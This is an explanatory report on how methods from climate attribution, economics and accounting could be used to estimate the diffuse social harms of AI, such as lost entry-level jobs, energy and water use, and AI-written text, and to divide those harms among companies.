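# Attributing Widespread, Indirect Social Harms to AI Systems and the Companies Behind Them

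## What it means to trace a widespread harm to AI

People blame artificial intelligence for harms that no single accident or victim shows clearly, such as worse public debate, fewer first jobs for graduates, and electricity and capital drawn away from other uses. These harms are diffuse, meaning they are spread thinly across many people and often reach them through several intermediate steps. Attribution means estimating how much of an observed harm is due to a given cause. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, economists and courts have methods for this, and researchers have begun to apply those methods to AI and to the companies that build and use it.

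One graduate's job search shows how hard it can be to trace a harm to AI. Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in industrial and systems engineering. By August she had sent out about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews but no offers, Gaines (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*. Chang suspects AI, which she thinks does entry-level work very efficiently. Among the economists Gaines interviewed, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks AI is part of the explanation, while David Deming of Harvard thinks remote work is a more likely cause because beginners are harder to train from afar.

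Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *The Trouble with Timing* that the AI explanation has an implausible timeline, and they point to interest rates instead. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), and newcomers usually suffer first when firms stop hiring. Fortune (2026) lists other possible explanations, including earlier overhiring by technology firms and noise left in the data by the pandemic. No one could distinguish between these explanations using only Chang's own record of applications and rejections.

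### Four questions

"Is AI taking graduates' jobs?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

One question in tracing a widespread harm to AI is whether anything has got worse. Climate scientists call this step detection, which *The Law and Science of Climate Change Attribution* (Burger, Wentz and Horton, 2020) describes as showing a statistically significant change without assigning a cause. Gaines cites an unemployment rate of 5.7% for recent US graduates in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers. Detecting a change would require comparing that gap with the gap in earlier years, because beginners may always have found work more slowly than everyone else.

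The next question is how much of the change is due to AI. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, treats attribution as a matter of degree. Its glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), defines attribution as "evaluating the relative contributions of multiple causal factors", together with an assessment of confidence. By that definition, Brynjolfsson and Deming could both be partly right, and the useful answer would be AI's share of the change, with a margin of error.

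Dividing the share of a harm due to AI among particular companies and users is a separate task, which may be called apportionment. Burger and colleagues call the climate version source attribution and note that researchers commonly view it as a field of its own. An economist might establish that AI had removed a tenth of junior posts without knowing whose models were responsible, and data on every company's share of AI sales would not show whether AI had affected jobs at all.

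The last question is how to value the loss. Months without pay are easy to value, but the effects can last longer. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarises research finding that people who start out in a weak job market tend to earn less and advance more slowly afterwards. Anyone valuing the loss must therefore choose how many years to include. They must also decide whether to subtract gains, such as the wages an employer saves, when those gains go to different people.

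### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by who holds that interest. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. When the system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such injuries to all the people of colour whom the system affects, even if they are strangers to one another. But everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to that interest is societal harm, which goes beyond the sum of the individual injuries. Smuha finds the same structure where AI helps to manipulate voters, which damages elections, and where it guides officials' decisions,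 which can weaken the rule of law.

The distinction between collective and societal harm affects measurement. A collective harm is the sum of individual injuries, so anyone able to measure each injury could in principle measure the whole, but a societal harm is not such a sum. This is one reason to expect better numbers for lost first jobs, which are mostly a collective harm in Smuha's sense, than for a decline in public debate, which is mostly a societal one. Smuha's word "wrongful" also adds a requirement that statistics cannot show has been met. An employer that buys software instead of hiring a graduate ordinarily breaks no law, so a study could show that AI eliminated a great many jobs without establishing whether anybody did wrong.

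Two obstacles keep injured people from establishing the facts for themselves. The "knowledge gap problem", as Smuha calls it, is that AI systems are opaque, and so is the way companies use them: people often do not know that a system has harmed them, and those who do know struggle to prove the causal link. Her "threshold problem" is that each person's harm may look too small to justify the cost of a challenge. A job applicant meets both. A rejection seldom comes with its real reason, and one lost opening is a poor ground for a lawsuit, however large the total over all applicants. (Smuha also describes an "egocentrism problem", in which people consent to a practice for their own benefit and so give up protections that would have helped others.)

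Societal harm is also hard to trace because it often appears long after the system is used and tends to come from repeated use, so no single use looks harmful. For this reason, Smuha compares it to pollution and borrows remedies from environmental law that do not require proof of individual harm. She acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since damage to the rule of law is harder to see and measure than an oil leak. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and similarly found that the large-scale risks described there rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate. They recorded what scholars have written without judging how plausible any of the risks are.

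### The vocabulary of causes

Any claim that AI caused part of a harm compares the world with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without that cause. Climate scientists can simulate the counterfactual. Burger and colleagues explain that they run a climate model under present conditions, run it again without the human influence, and compare the results. For employment, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that no experiment allows a comparison between a world with AI and a world without it. The claim also needs to specify whether the counterfactual removes all AI or only one company's AI, because in the second case an employer might have bought a rival's product and hired just as few graduates.

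Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers look for people whom it affected less. Exposure is the degree to which a person, job or place is in contact with the suspected cause. Economists give occupations exposure scores for AI, with software development high and construction low. A high score usually means that AI could do much of the work, which doesn't show that any employer has used it that way.

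With exposure measured, a researcher can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Suppose unemployment among young people rises from 4% to 7% in exposed jobs and from 4% to 5% in less exposed jobs. The estimated effect is the three-point rise minus the one-point rise, or two points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. It assumes that without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which no one can check directly. The method can also understate diffuse harms. If AI itself caused the one-point rise in the less exposed jobs, perhaps because displaced workers crowded into them, the method subtracts that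 harm from the estimate. It would completely miss a harm that fell on everyone equally.

Emanuel applies the same logic to remote work. The analysis sorts occupations into two groups by how easily people can do them from home, then compares how the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates changed in each group from before the pandemic to after it. Software engineering is classified as a job people can do remotely, and mechanical engineering as one they cannot.

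A confounder is another factor that moves with the suspected cause and could explain the harm instead. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining...* (2026), the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the occupations most exposed to AI are often those that shifted most towards remote and hybrid work. Researchers who compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones may therefore mistake an effect of working from home for an effect of AI. Interest rates can mislead in the same way only if they hit AI-exposed jobs harder than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by comparing each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates with its exposure to AI.

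Even a sound estimate for a whole population does not establish whether AI kept Chang from getting a job. General causation concerns whether something can cause a kind of harm, such as whether AI tools can lead firms to hire fewer beginners. Specific causation concerns whether it caused a particular instance of that harm, such as whether one of those 450 applications would have succeeded without AI. Data on thousands of employers might settle the general question but give only a probability for Chang. If a manager wrote in an email that "we bought the software instead", that would be strong evidence about one vacancy but almost no evidence about the labour market.

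### From the chip to the user

Apportioning responsibility for a harm requires identifying everyone who might share it, and for AI the list is long. Chip companies design and manufacture the processors, and data centre operators house, power and cool them. A developer uses these processors to build an AI model. Other firms may build products on that model, such as a coding assistant or a program that screens job applications. A deployer, such as a bank or a government agency, uses the product in its own operations, and a user, who may be an employee or a member of the public, gives it instructions. Many of the people harmed are not part of this chain. Chang, for example, could be harmed without ever having used the software that an employer bought instead of hiring a junior analyst.

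Harms can arise at different points in the chain from building an AI system to using it. Data centres consume the electricity, deployers make the hiring decisions, and users choose to publish misleading posts. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that those who gain from automation may be quite distinct from those it displaces. They added that social harms such as reduced trust in online sources "could be complex and diffuse", which makes it hard to hold any one company strictly liable.

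Smuha describes this as the problem of "many hands" and finds it at three levels. Inside an AI system, components from several makers interact, and it may be unclear which component or interaction caused the harm. Inside the organisation that deploys the system, many people contribute to the harmful practice. Across the network of organisations using similar systems, she thinks identifying the problematic cause becomes "virtually impossible", and there may be no single cause. The relevant records are also scattered across organisations. A developer can see how much a customer uses its model, and the customer knows which vacancies it left unfilled, but neither usually has both facts.

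### Why carbon is the tempting model

Greenhouse gases also come from many sources and harm people far away and much later, yet five properties allow scientists to quantify them.

Companies report their carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes, a unit that means the same in every country and year. The effects of those emissions can also be added together. Warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, according to Il Bo Live's *IPCC: Nearly direct correlation between emissions and global warming*, an article in the University of Padua's magazine. The nearly 2,500 billion tonnes emitted since 1850 thus correspond to roughly 1.1°C, and a company responsible for one billion of them to about 0.00045°C. Job losses may not add up this way. If an employer cuts a junior post only because money is tight and an AI tool is available, removing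 either cause would restore the post. Each cause therefore accounts for the whole loss, and the two shares add up to 200%.

Carbon dioxide also stays in the air long enough to spread evenly through the lower atmosphere, which is why the IPCC calls it a well-mixed greenhouse gas. A tonne from Texas therefore warms the planet as much as a tonne from Poland, and a network of surface stations can measure the gas's average global concentration. Laboratory experiments show, independently of the temperature record, that greenhouse gases trap heat. The physics also predicts a pattern that other causes would not produce. Burger and colleagues point out that the lower stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. Finally, estimates of emissions go back to 1850, whereas ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass public, was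 released only in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.

Each property can serve as a test for a harm that people blame on AI.

| Property of carbon | Test for an AI harm | What becomes difficult if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One physical unit | Can everyone count the suspected cause in the same unit? | Comparing companies, or one year with another |
| Additive | Do several contributions together do as much harm as the sum of each alone? | Dividing the harm into shares |
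| Well mixed | Does a unit do the same harm wherever it comes from? | Charging companies by volume |
| Known physics | Does theory or experiment tie cause to effect, apart from the statistics? | Telling AI from its confounders |
| Long records | Do consistent measurements begin well before the cause did? | Showing that anything has changed |

Even carbon emissions pass all five tests only for their effect on global temperature. Burger and colleagues warn that attribution gets harder as it moves from long-term global averages to local events, and that gaps in data and uncertain models make it difficult to trace a clear causal chain from one emitter to one harm. Flood damage to a house also depends on where the house was built and how well the town maintained its drains.

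## Emissions inventories and counts of AI use

One way to put a number on a company's part in a harm is to count what the company does and multiply by the harm that each unit causes. Climate accountants do the first half of this with an emissions inventory, which lists a company's activities and estimates the greenhouse gases from each:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity might be litres of diesel or kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, and the emission factor is the amount of gas each unit produces. If a data centre uses one million kWh in a year, all from a gas-fired power station that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, its electricity accounts for 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Chemistry fixes how much carbon dioxide comes from burning a given amount of a given fuel, so nobody needs to measure the gas at the chimney.

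### Why one tonne appears in several accounts

Companies commonly report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along its chain of suppliers and customers, from the manufacture of its computers to the use of the products it sells.

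The 400 tonnes therefore belong in at least four accounts. The power company reports them under Scope 1 and the data centre's operator under Scope 2. A bank that rents all the servers reports them under Scope 3, and so does the producer that sold the gas. Adding up the four reports would give 1,600 tonnes. The overlap is deliberate, because each company can do something about the emissions. The power company can change its fuel, for example, and the bank can run fewer computations. In principle only one company counts a given tonne under Scope 1, so accountants add up Scope 1 alone when they want the total that entered the atmosphere.

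The Carbon Majors database avoids most of this overlap by assigning fossil fuel producers the emissions from burning the fuel they sell. Callahan and Mankin (2025) use the database in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* to estimate damage from extreme heat. They report that its compilers multiply production figures from public sources, such as regulatory filings, by standard emission factors. The totals combine Scope 1 emissions with the Scope 3 emissions from customers' use of the fuel. For 1920 to 2020, the totals are 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon for Saudi Aramco, 14.2 billion for Chevron and 13.2 billion for ExxonMobil. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) Callahan and Mankin think the totals are probably too low because they omit Scope 2 emissions, leaks and spills, and because companies under-reported their production early in the twentieth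 century.

Each barrel of oil is extracted only once, so counting emissions at the well assigns each tonne of carbon dioxide to a single producer. An equally consistent database of carmakers would assign much of the same carbon dioxide to Toyota and Ford. The number of tonnes follows from the chemistry of the fuel, but which company they are assigned to is a convention. Anyone drawing up an inventory for AI faces the same choice among developers, deployers and users.

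### What would change if the activity stopped

Scopes and producer totals are forms of attributional accounting, which divides existing emissions among those who contributed to them. Consequential accounting instead estimates how total emissions would change if an activity stopped.

A company's total emissions can differ greatly from the amount by which world emissions would have fallen without it. If Chevron had stopped pumping oil, other producers would have sold some of the missing barrels, and world emissions would have fallen by less than Chevron's total. Callahan and Mankin subtract one company's emissions from a climate model's inputs but hold other producers' sales constant, so their method does not estimate this substitution. The same issue arises with employers who would switch to a rival's AI model if the one they use were unavailable.

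Electricity raises a similar problem. An average emission factor spreads the emissions from all the power stations on a grid over all its customers. But an extra kWh used on a still winter evening may come from a gas plant started to meet the extra demand, while one used on a windy night may come from turbines that would otherwise have been idle. The average is therefore a reasonable way to divide total emissions among customers, but a poor guide to how much a new data centre will add to them.

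### AI's own energy, water and carbon

Inventories fit AI best when the harm is AI's own use of resources. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant. They included machines kept idle for busy periods, added the energy for cooling and other overheads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure would have been 0.10 watt-hours if they had counted only the active AI chips in the most efficient data centres, a method similar to the one outside researchers had often used.

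The carbon calculation follows the inventory formula:

0.00024 kWh × 94 g per kWh ≈ 0.023 g

Elsworth and colleagues added 0.010 grams of Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions, which include hardware manufacturing, for a total of about 0.03 grams per prompt. They estimated water consumption at 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops.

The factor of 94 grams depends on an accounting choice. The grids that supplied Google's data centres in 2024 averaged 345 grams per kWh, and Google subtracted 251 grams for the carbon-free energy it had bought. The Protocol calls the lower figure market-based and the higher one location-based. With the location-based factor, the emissions from the same prompt's electricity would be 0.083 grams, nearly four times as much. Neither figure shows whether Google's purchases led anyone to build a wind farm that would not otherwise exist.

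Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Mistral, a French developer, assessed its Large 2 model with the French environmental agency and a consulting firm. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the assessment attributed 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water to a response of 400 tokens (words or word fragments). Those figures are 38 times Google's for carbon and more than 170 times Google's for water, but Google's are for a median prompt, not a 400-token response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about 0.3 millilitres of water, but he did not explain which equipment the figures covered.

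Multiplying Google's number by the number of prompts also does not give an accurate total. The number is a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose to represent a typical user's prompt. A small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and the median does not reflect how much. The number excludes model training, data storage, users' devices and networks outside Google's data centres.

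Training emissions occur before anyone uses the model, so an accountant who wants to include them must spread them over its uses. If training emitted 10,000 tonnes, each prompt would account for one gram if the model answered 10 billion prompts over its lifetime, or a tenth of a gram if it answered 100 billion. No one knows the total number of prompts until the company retires the model. Google also uses large models to train smaller, cheaper ones, and the accountant must decide how much of the large model's training emissions to assign to each smaller model. Consequential accounting would assign no past training emissions to an additional prompt, since that prompt cannot change them, although expected demand does influence how much a company spends on training its next model.

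Emission factors for AI change much faster than those for fuel. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold and its emissions 44-fold, so even an accurate figure soon goes out of date. Total emissions can rise even when emissions per prompt fall. Google's overall emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Their report for the German Informatics Society calls for independent verification in place of companies' self-reporting. It also separates AI's direct footprint from wider effects that a count of electricity and water does not cover, such as the extra consumption that results when AI makes something cheaper.

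Deciding what counts as AI is also difficult. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that utilities already meter electricity and water, but separating AI-related use from the rest is much harder. One of their examples is a search engine whose results indirectly generate data for training AI models. Once accountants agree on such boundaries, they can report AI's emissions in grams of carbon dioxide, like any other industry's.

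### Counting AI-written text

Few publishers label AI-written text, so researchers must estimate even how much of it there is. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. In 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they extended each word's 2021–2022 frequency trend to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency that year.

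"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, which suggests that authors used a language model on at least that share. Counting several such words together raises this minimum, because different AI-assisted abstracts contain different ones. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

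The types of excess words support this explanation. During the pandemic, almost all of them were about the subject, such as "respiratory", whereas in 2024 almost all were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. The method cannot distinguish a model's prose from the prose of people who have picked up its style, and it misses authors who delete the telltale words. The minimum estimate was about 5% for Britain and 20% for China, but Kobak and colleagues note that native English speakers may use AI just as often and edit its output better.

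The 13.5% turned out to be far below later estimates. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why with a short derivation. The share of papers containing a word is a mixture of its frequency in human writing and its frequency in AI-assisted writing, so

AI-assisted share = (observed − human) / (AI-assisted − human)

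In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33% for human writing. The percentage of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it is unknown but cannot exceed 100%. Assuming that maximum, at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of abstracts were AI-assisted, whereas the simple excess is only 17 percentage points. Holzwarth and colleagues then chose sets of words so common that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

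They estimated with this method that 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025 were AI-assisted. For full papers the December figure was 89%, from a sample of open-access articles. A paper counted as AI-assisted may have had help in only one passage. In extracts of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections but 32% for methods sections. The estimates also assume that human vocabulary would have followed its 2018–2022 trend until 2025, an assumption that becomes less certain every year. But the results roughly agree with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing.

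To count AI writing in news and on the wider web, researchers mostly use detectors, which are programs trained to recognise it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector from Pangram Labs, whose staff are among the co-authors, on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies another version of the Pangram detector to new websites from the Internet Archive. For the web as a whole, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) both sample Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages. Search Engine Journal also reports an estimate by Graphite, a search-marketing firm.

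| Estimate by | Texts | Date | AI-written or AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles | Early 2026 | 49.9% (mainly AI-written) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
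| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |

The estimates vary partly because the texts differ in age, and much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a known publication date, and they found a date in the code of just 10% to 15% of pages.

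Age cannot explain why two teams using the same archive and a detector from the same family put the English-language share at 10% and 32.8%. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged as showing significant signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also counted AI-edited pages, excluded very short ones, and corrected for the detector's mistakes. To measure false alarms, they ran the detector on pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text was online. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They used samples of known origin to measure how much AI text it missed. The correction uses the same algebra as the word counts. For example, if a detector flags 20% of pages, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 72%, the true share is (20 − 5)/(72 − 5), or about 22%. Their estimate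 seems the better guide to how much text AI has written or edited, though the samples of known origin may not resemble the web.

### From a count to a harm

A researcher would need the equivalent of an emission factor, such as the number of false claims per AI-written article, to turn any of these shares into a quantity of harm. Russell and colleagues come closest to supplying one. They checked 100 newspaper articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim (one that is fluent but false or unsupported) in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones.

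The difference is 36 percentage points. About 9,800 articles in the full collection were labelled wholly AI-generated, so the inventory formula gives:

9,800 × 0.36 ≈ 3,500 additional articles with a false claim

Because the sample was only 200 articles, sampling error alone means the true count could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 4,500. A larger sample would not remove the confounders. AI use was much more common at papers with small circulations, and if those papers have fewer editors, they might print more errors with or without AI. The counterfactual is also unclear, because without AI a paper might not have published an article at all. And the count gives a wrong date the same weight as an invented quotation.

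The newspaper result doesn't carry over to the web either. Dolezal and colleagues took monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and tested whether factual errors became more common as the share of AI text rose. They found no significant relationship. Of the six feared effects they tested, only two tracked the AI share, with texts becoming more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. These correlations are weak evidence that AI caused the changes, since anything else that changed steadily over the same months would also correlate with the AI share. Smuha's definition of harm also requires a setback to someone's interests, and greater similarity in meaning is not yet one. That similarity might matter far more in election commentary than in product descriptions.

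A page of text can do more harm in one place than in another because more people may read it there, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. A plain count of pages therefore probably overstates how much AI text readers meet on the open web. Such a count also omits most of the big social media platforms, where much public debate happens.

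These methods do not divide the text among companies either. Kobak and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish one language model's influence from another's, and the web and newspaper estimates also combine all models. Developers' billing records could help, since they show how many tokens each customer bought, but they would not distinguish accurate weather reports from invented quotations of the same length.

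## How climate science links one company's emissions to damage

An inventory gives a company's emissions in tonnes. To link those emissions to the crops, wages and lives lost in a heatwave, climate scientists must estimate how much the emissions warmed the planet, how much hotter that made a particular place, and how much damage the extra heat did there. They started with an easier problem, estimating how much all human emissions together had changed the odds of a single flood or heatwave.

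### The odds of a single event

Heatwaves happened before anyone burned coal, so scientists usually can't claim that a particular one would never have occurred without warming. Event attribution instead compares its probability in two worlds. Researchers run a climate model many times with the human influence and many times without it, and count how often each set of runs produces weather as extreme as the event they are studying. If P1 is the probability with warming and P0 the probability without it, the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is:

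FAR = 1 − P0/P1

Suppose a flood occurs in 30 of 1,000 simulated years with warming and in 10 of 1,000 without it. Warming has tripled the risk, so the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − 10/30, or two-thirds. The Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen (2003) first proposed a scientific basis for holding emitters liable in *Liability for climate change*. In Callahan and Mankin's summary of the reasoning, those who contributed to the warming are proportionally liable for two-thirds of the harm from such a flood.

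Allen and colleagues tested the approach on the European heatwave of 2003, which killed thousands of people. They found that emissions had at least doubled the risk of such an event and more likely quadrupled it, according to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004). That makes the FAR at least a half and more likely three-quarters. Slides from the University of Oxford describe P0 as the less certain of the two probabilities. It is hard to estimate because nobody can observe today's world without its emissions.

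The FAR measures a change in how often an event occurs, but damage also depends on how intense the event is. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimate that warming made the June 2021 heatwave in the western United States more than 10,000 times more likely and 3.1°C hotter. The first figure gives a FAR above 99.99%, which would attribute almost all the damage to warming. The second suggests that the same weather in a cooler climate would still have brought a hot spell, but one 3.1°C milder, and that warming accounts only for the difference in damage between the two. Callahan and Mankin therefore use intensity.

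### Dividing the heat among 180 producers

Quilcaille and colleagues extended event attribution to hundreds of heatwaves and to individual fossil fuel and cement producers. They took 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For each one, they fitted a statistical distribution to the region's temperatures over the same dates in every year on record, and let the centre of the distribution shift with global warming:

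centre = μ0 + μ1 × global warming

Here μ1 is how many degrees local heat rises for each degree of global warming. Entering the actual warming at the time of the event gives P1, and entering the 1850–1900 level gives P0. The researchers repeated the calculation with simulated temperatures from climate models and dropped 13 heatwaves that failed their checks. Warming had made all the remaining 213 hotter and more likely. It made the median heatwave 1.4°C hotter in 2000–2009 and 2.2°C hotter in 2020–2023.

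Researchers divided the warming among producers by running a simplified climate model repeatedly, each time without one producer's carbon dioxide and methane. The 180 producers, which include state industries such as Chinese coal, accounted for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023. The 14 largest accounted for about half of the 0.67°C.

One producer's emissions can add little to a heatwave's temperature but make the heatwave far more likely. Saudi Aramco's emissions made the heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average, as Carbon Brief reports, and made 51 of them at least 10,000 times more likely. Even Elgaugol, which emitted the least of the 180 producers, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

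These multiples are large because the starting probabilities are small. Suppose a heatwave had a one in 10 million chance of occurring before industrialisation and has a one in 100 chance now. A producer that accounts for a tenth of today's probability has added one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance, and nine other producers could each have added as much.

The method used by Quilcaille and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that one producer's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible. Each additional bit of warming raises the odds of an extreme heatwave by more than the last, so a producer adds much more to the odds in a world that others have already warmed than in one that nobody has. Quilcaille and colleagues calculated both effects and averaged them, and for a very rare event nearly all of the average comes from the already warmed world.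 The rarest heatwaves also have the most uncertain odds, as Scientific American notes. The estimates of how many degrees each producer added to a heatwave are more trustworthy, though less striking.

The list of heatwaves also has gaps. Only nine of the 226 were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where governments and aid agencies report a much smaller share of the heatwaves that occur. Callahan and Mankin find some of the heaviest economic losses in those regions.

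### From Chevron's oil to lost income

Callahan and Mankin extended the calculation to estimate the monetary damage from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They subtracted one company's emissions and took the change in the outcome as that company's effect, a method called a leave-one-out comparison.

Callahan and Mankin begin with FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature over time from a history of emissions. It runs quickly because it calculates only one temperature for the whole planet. They ran it with 1,001 settings to cover the uncertainty about how the climate responds. Removing Chevron's emissions lowered the modeled temperature in 2020 by about 0.025°C. The rule of thumb of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gives nearly the same answer. Chevron's 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon make 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which corresponds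 to about 0.023°C of warming.

People are affected by local temperatures, so the next step is to convert global warming into regional warming, a method called pattern scaling. Callahan and Mankin used 80 runs of full-scale climate models to estimate how much each region's five hottest days of the year warm for every degree of global warming. If those days warm by 1.6°C per degree in a particular region, Chevron's 0.025°C contribution to global warming makes them 0.04°C hotter there.

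A damage function then converts the heat into lost income. Callahan and Mankin estimated theirs from temperatures and economic growth in regions around the world from 1979 to 2016. They compared each region's hotter years with its own cooler years and removed anything that affected all regions in the same year, such as a global recession. The effect of heat depends on how warm the region already is:

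change in growth per extra degree = β1 + β2 × average temperature

In the tropics, one extra degree on the hottest days cuts that year's economic growth by more than one percentage point. The effect shrinks in milder climates, and it is negligible or positive where the annual average temperature is below about 14°C.

In the last step, Callahan and Mankin subtract the losses in the world without Chevron's emissions from the losses in the actual world. For example, if a tropical region with a $100 billion economy loses one percentage point of growth per degree, Chevron's 0.04°C costs it 0.04% of its income, or $40 million, in a single year. They let each region recover over the next two or three years, because they found that growth picks up after a heatwave as farmers replant and people return to work. They add up the losses over every region and year, and repeat the calculation 10,000 times,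 each time drawing a different climate setting, heat pattern and damage function.

"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" estimates that the world would have been $28 trillion richer without the extreme heat caused by emissions from 111 producers, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. It attributes $1.98 trillion of the loss to Chevron (0.79–3.57) and $2.05 trillion to Saudi Aramco (0.85–3.64). The five largest producers together lowered average incomes by more than 1% across much of South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Losses were smaller in the United States and Europe, where four of the five have their headquarters.

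### What the dollar figure depends on

The total depends heavily on the year the count of emissions starts. For a hypothetical producer responsible for 5% of global emissions, Callahan and Mankin estimate losses of $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion for 1977, the date of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion for 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus. The physics is the same in all three cases, and the choice of date depends on whether a company should pay for harm it could not have foreseen, which Callahan and Mankin leave to lawyers and courts.

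Estimates for a single heatwave are much less certain than the totals. Callahan and Mankin applied their method to four heatwaves, with these results for Chevron:

| Heatwave | Extra heat from the five largest producers | Loss attributed to Chevron (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | 0.08°C | $1.9 billion (0.31 to 4.68) |
| France, 2003 | 0.11°C | $3.0 billion (0.05 to 7.05) |
| Russia, 2010 | 0.27°C | $2.8 billion (a gain of 0.99 to a loss of 7.69) |
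| United States, 2012 | 0.09°C | $28.8 billion (4 to 61) |

The five producers added the most heat in Russia, but Russia is also the only place where the range for Chevron includes a gain. Russia is cold on average, and the damage function is close to zero for cold regions. The function also describes how regions respond on average to heat, so the Russian figure is a prediction of what such a heatwave would normally cost, which may differ a good deal from what Russians lost in 2010. An insurer's claims records would be better evidence about a particular place, but they wouldn't cover the world.

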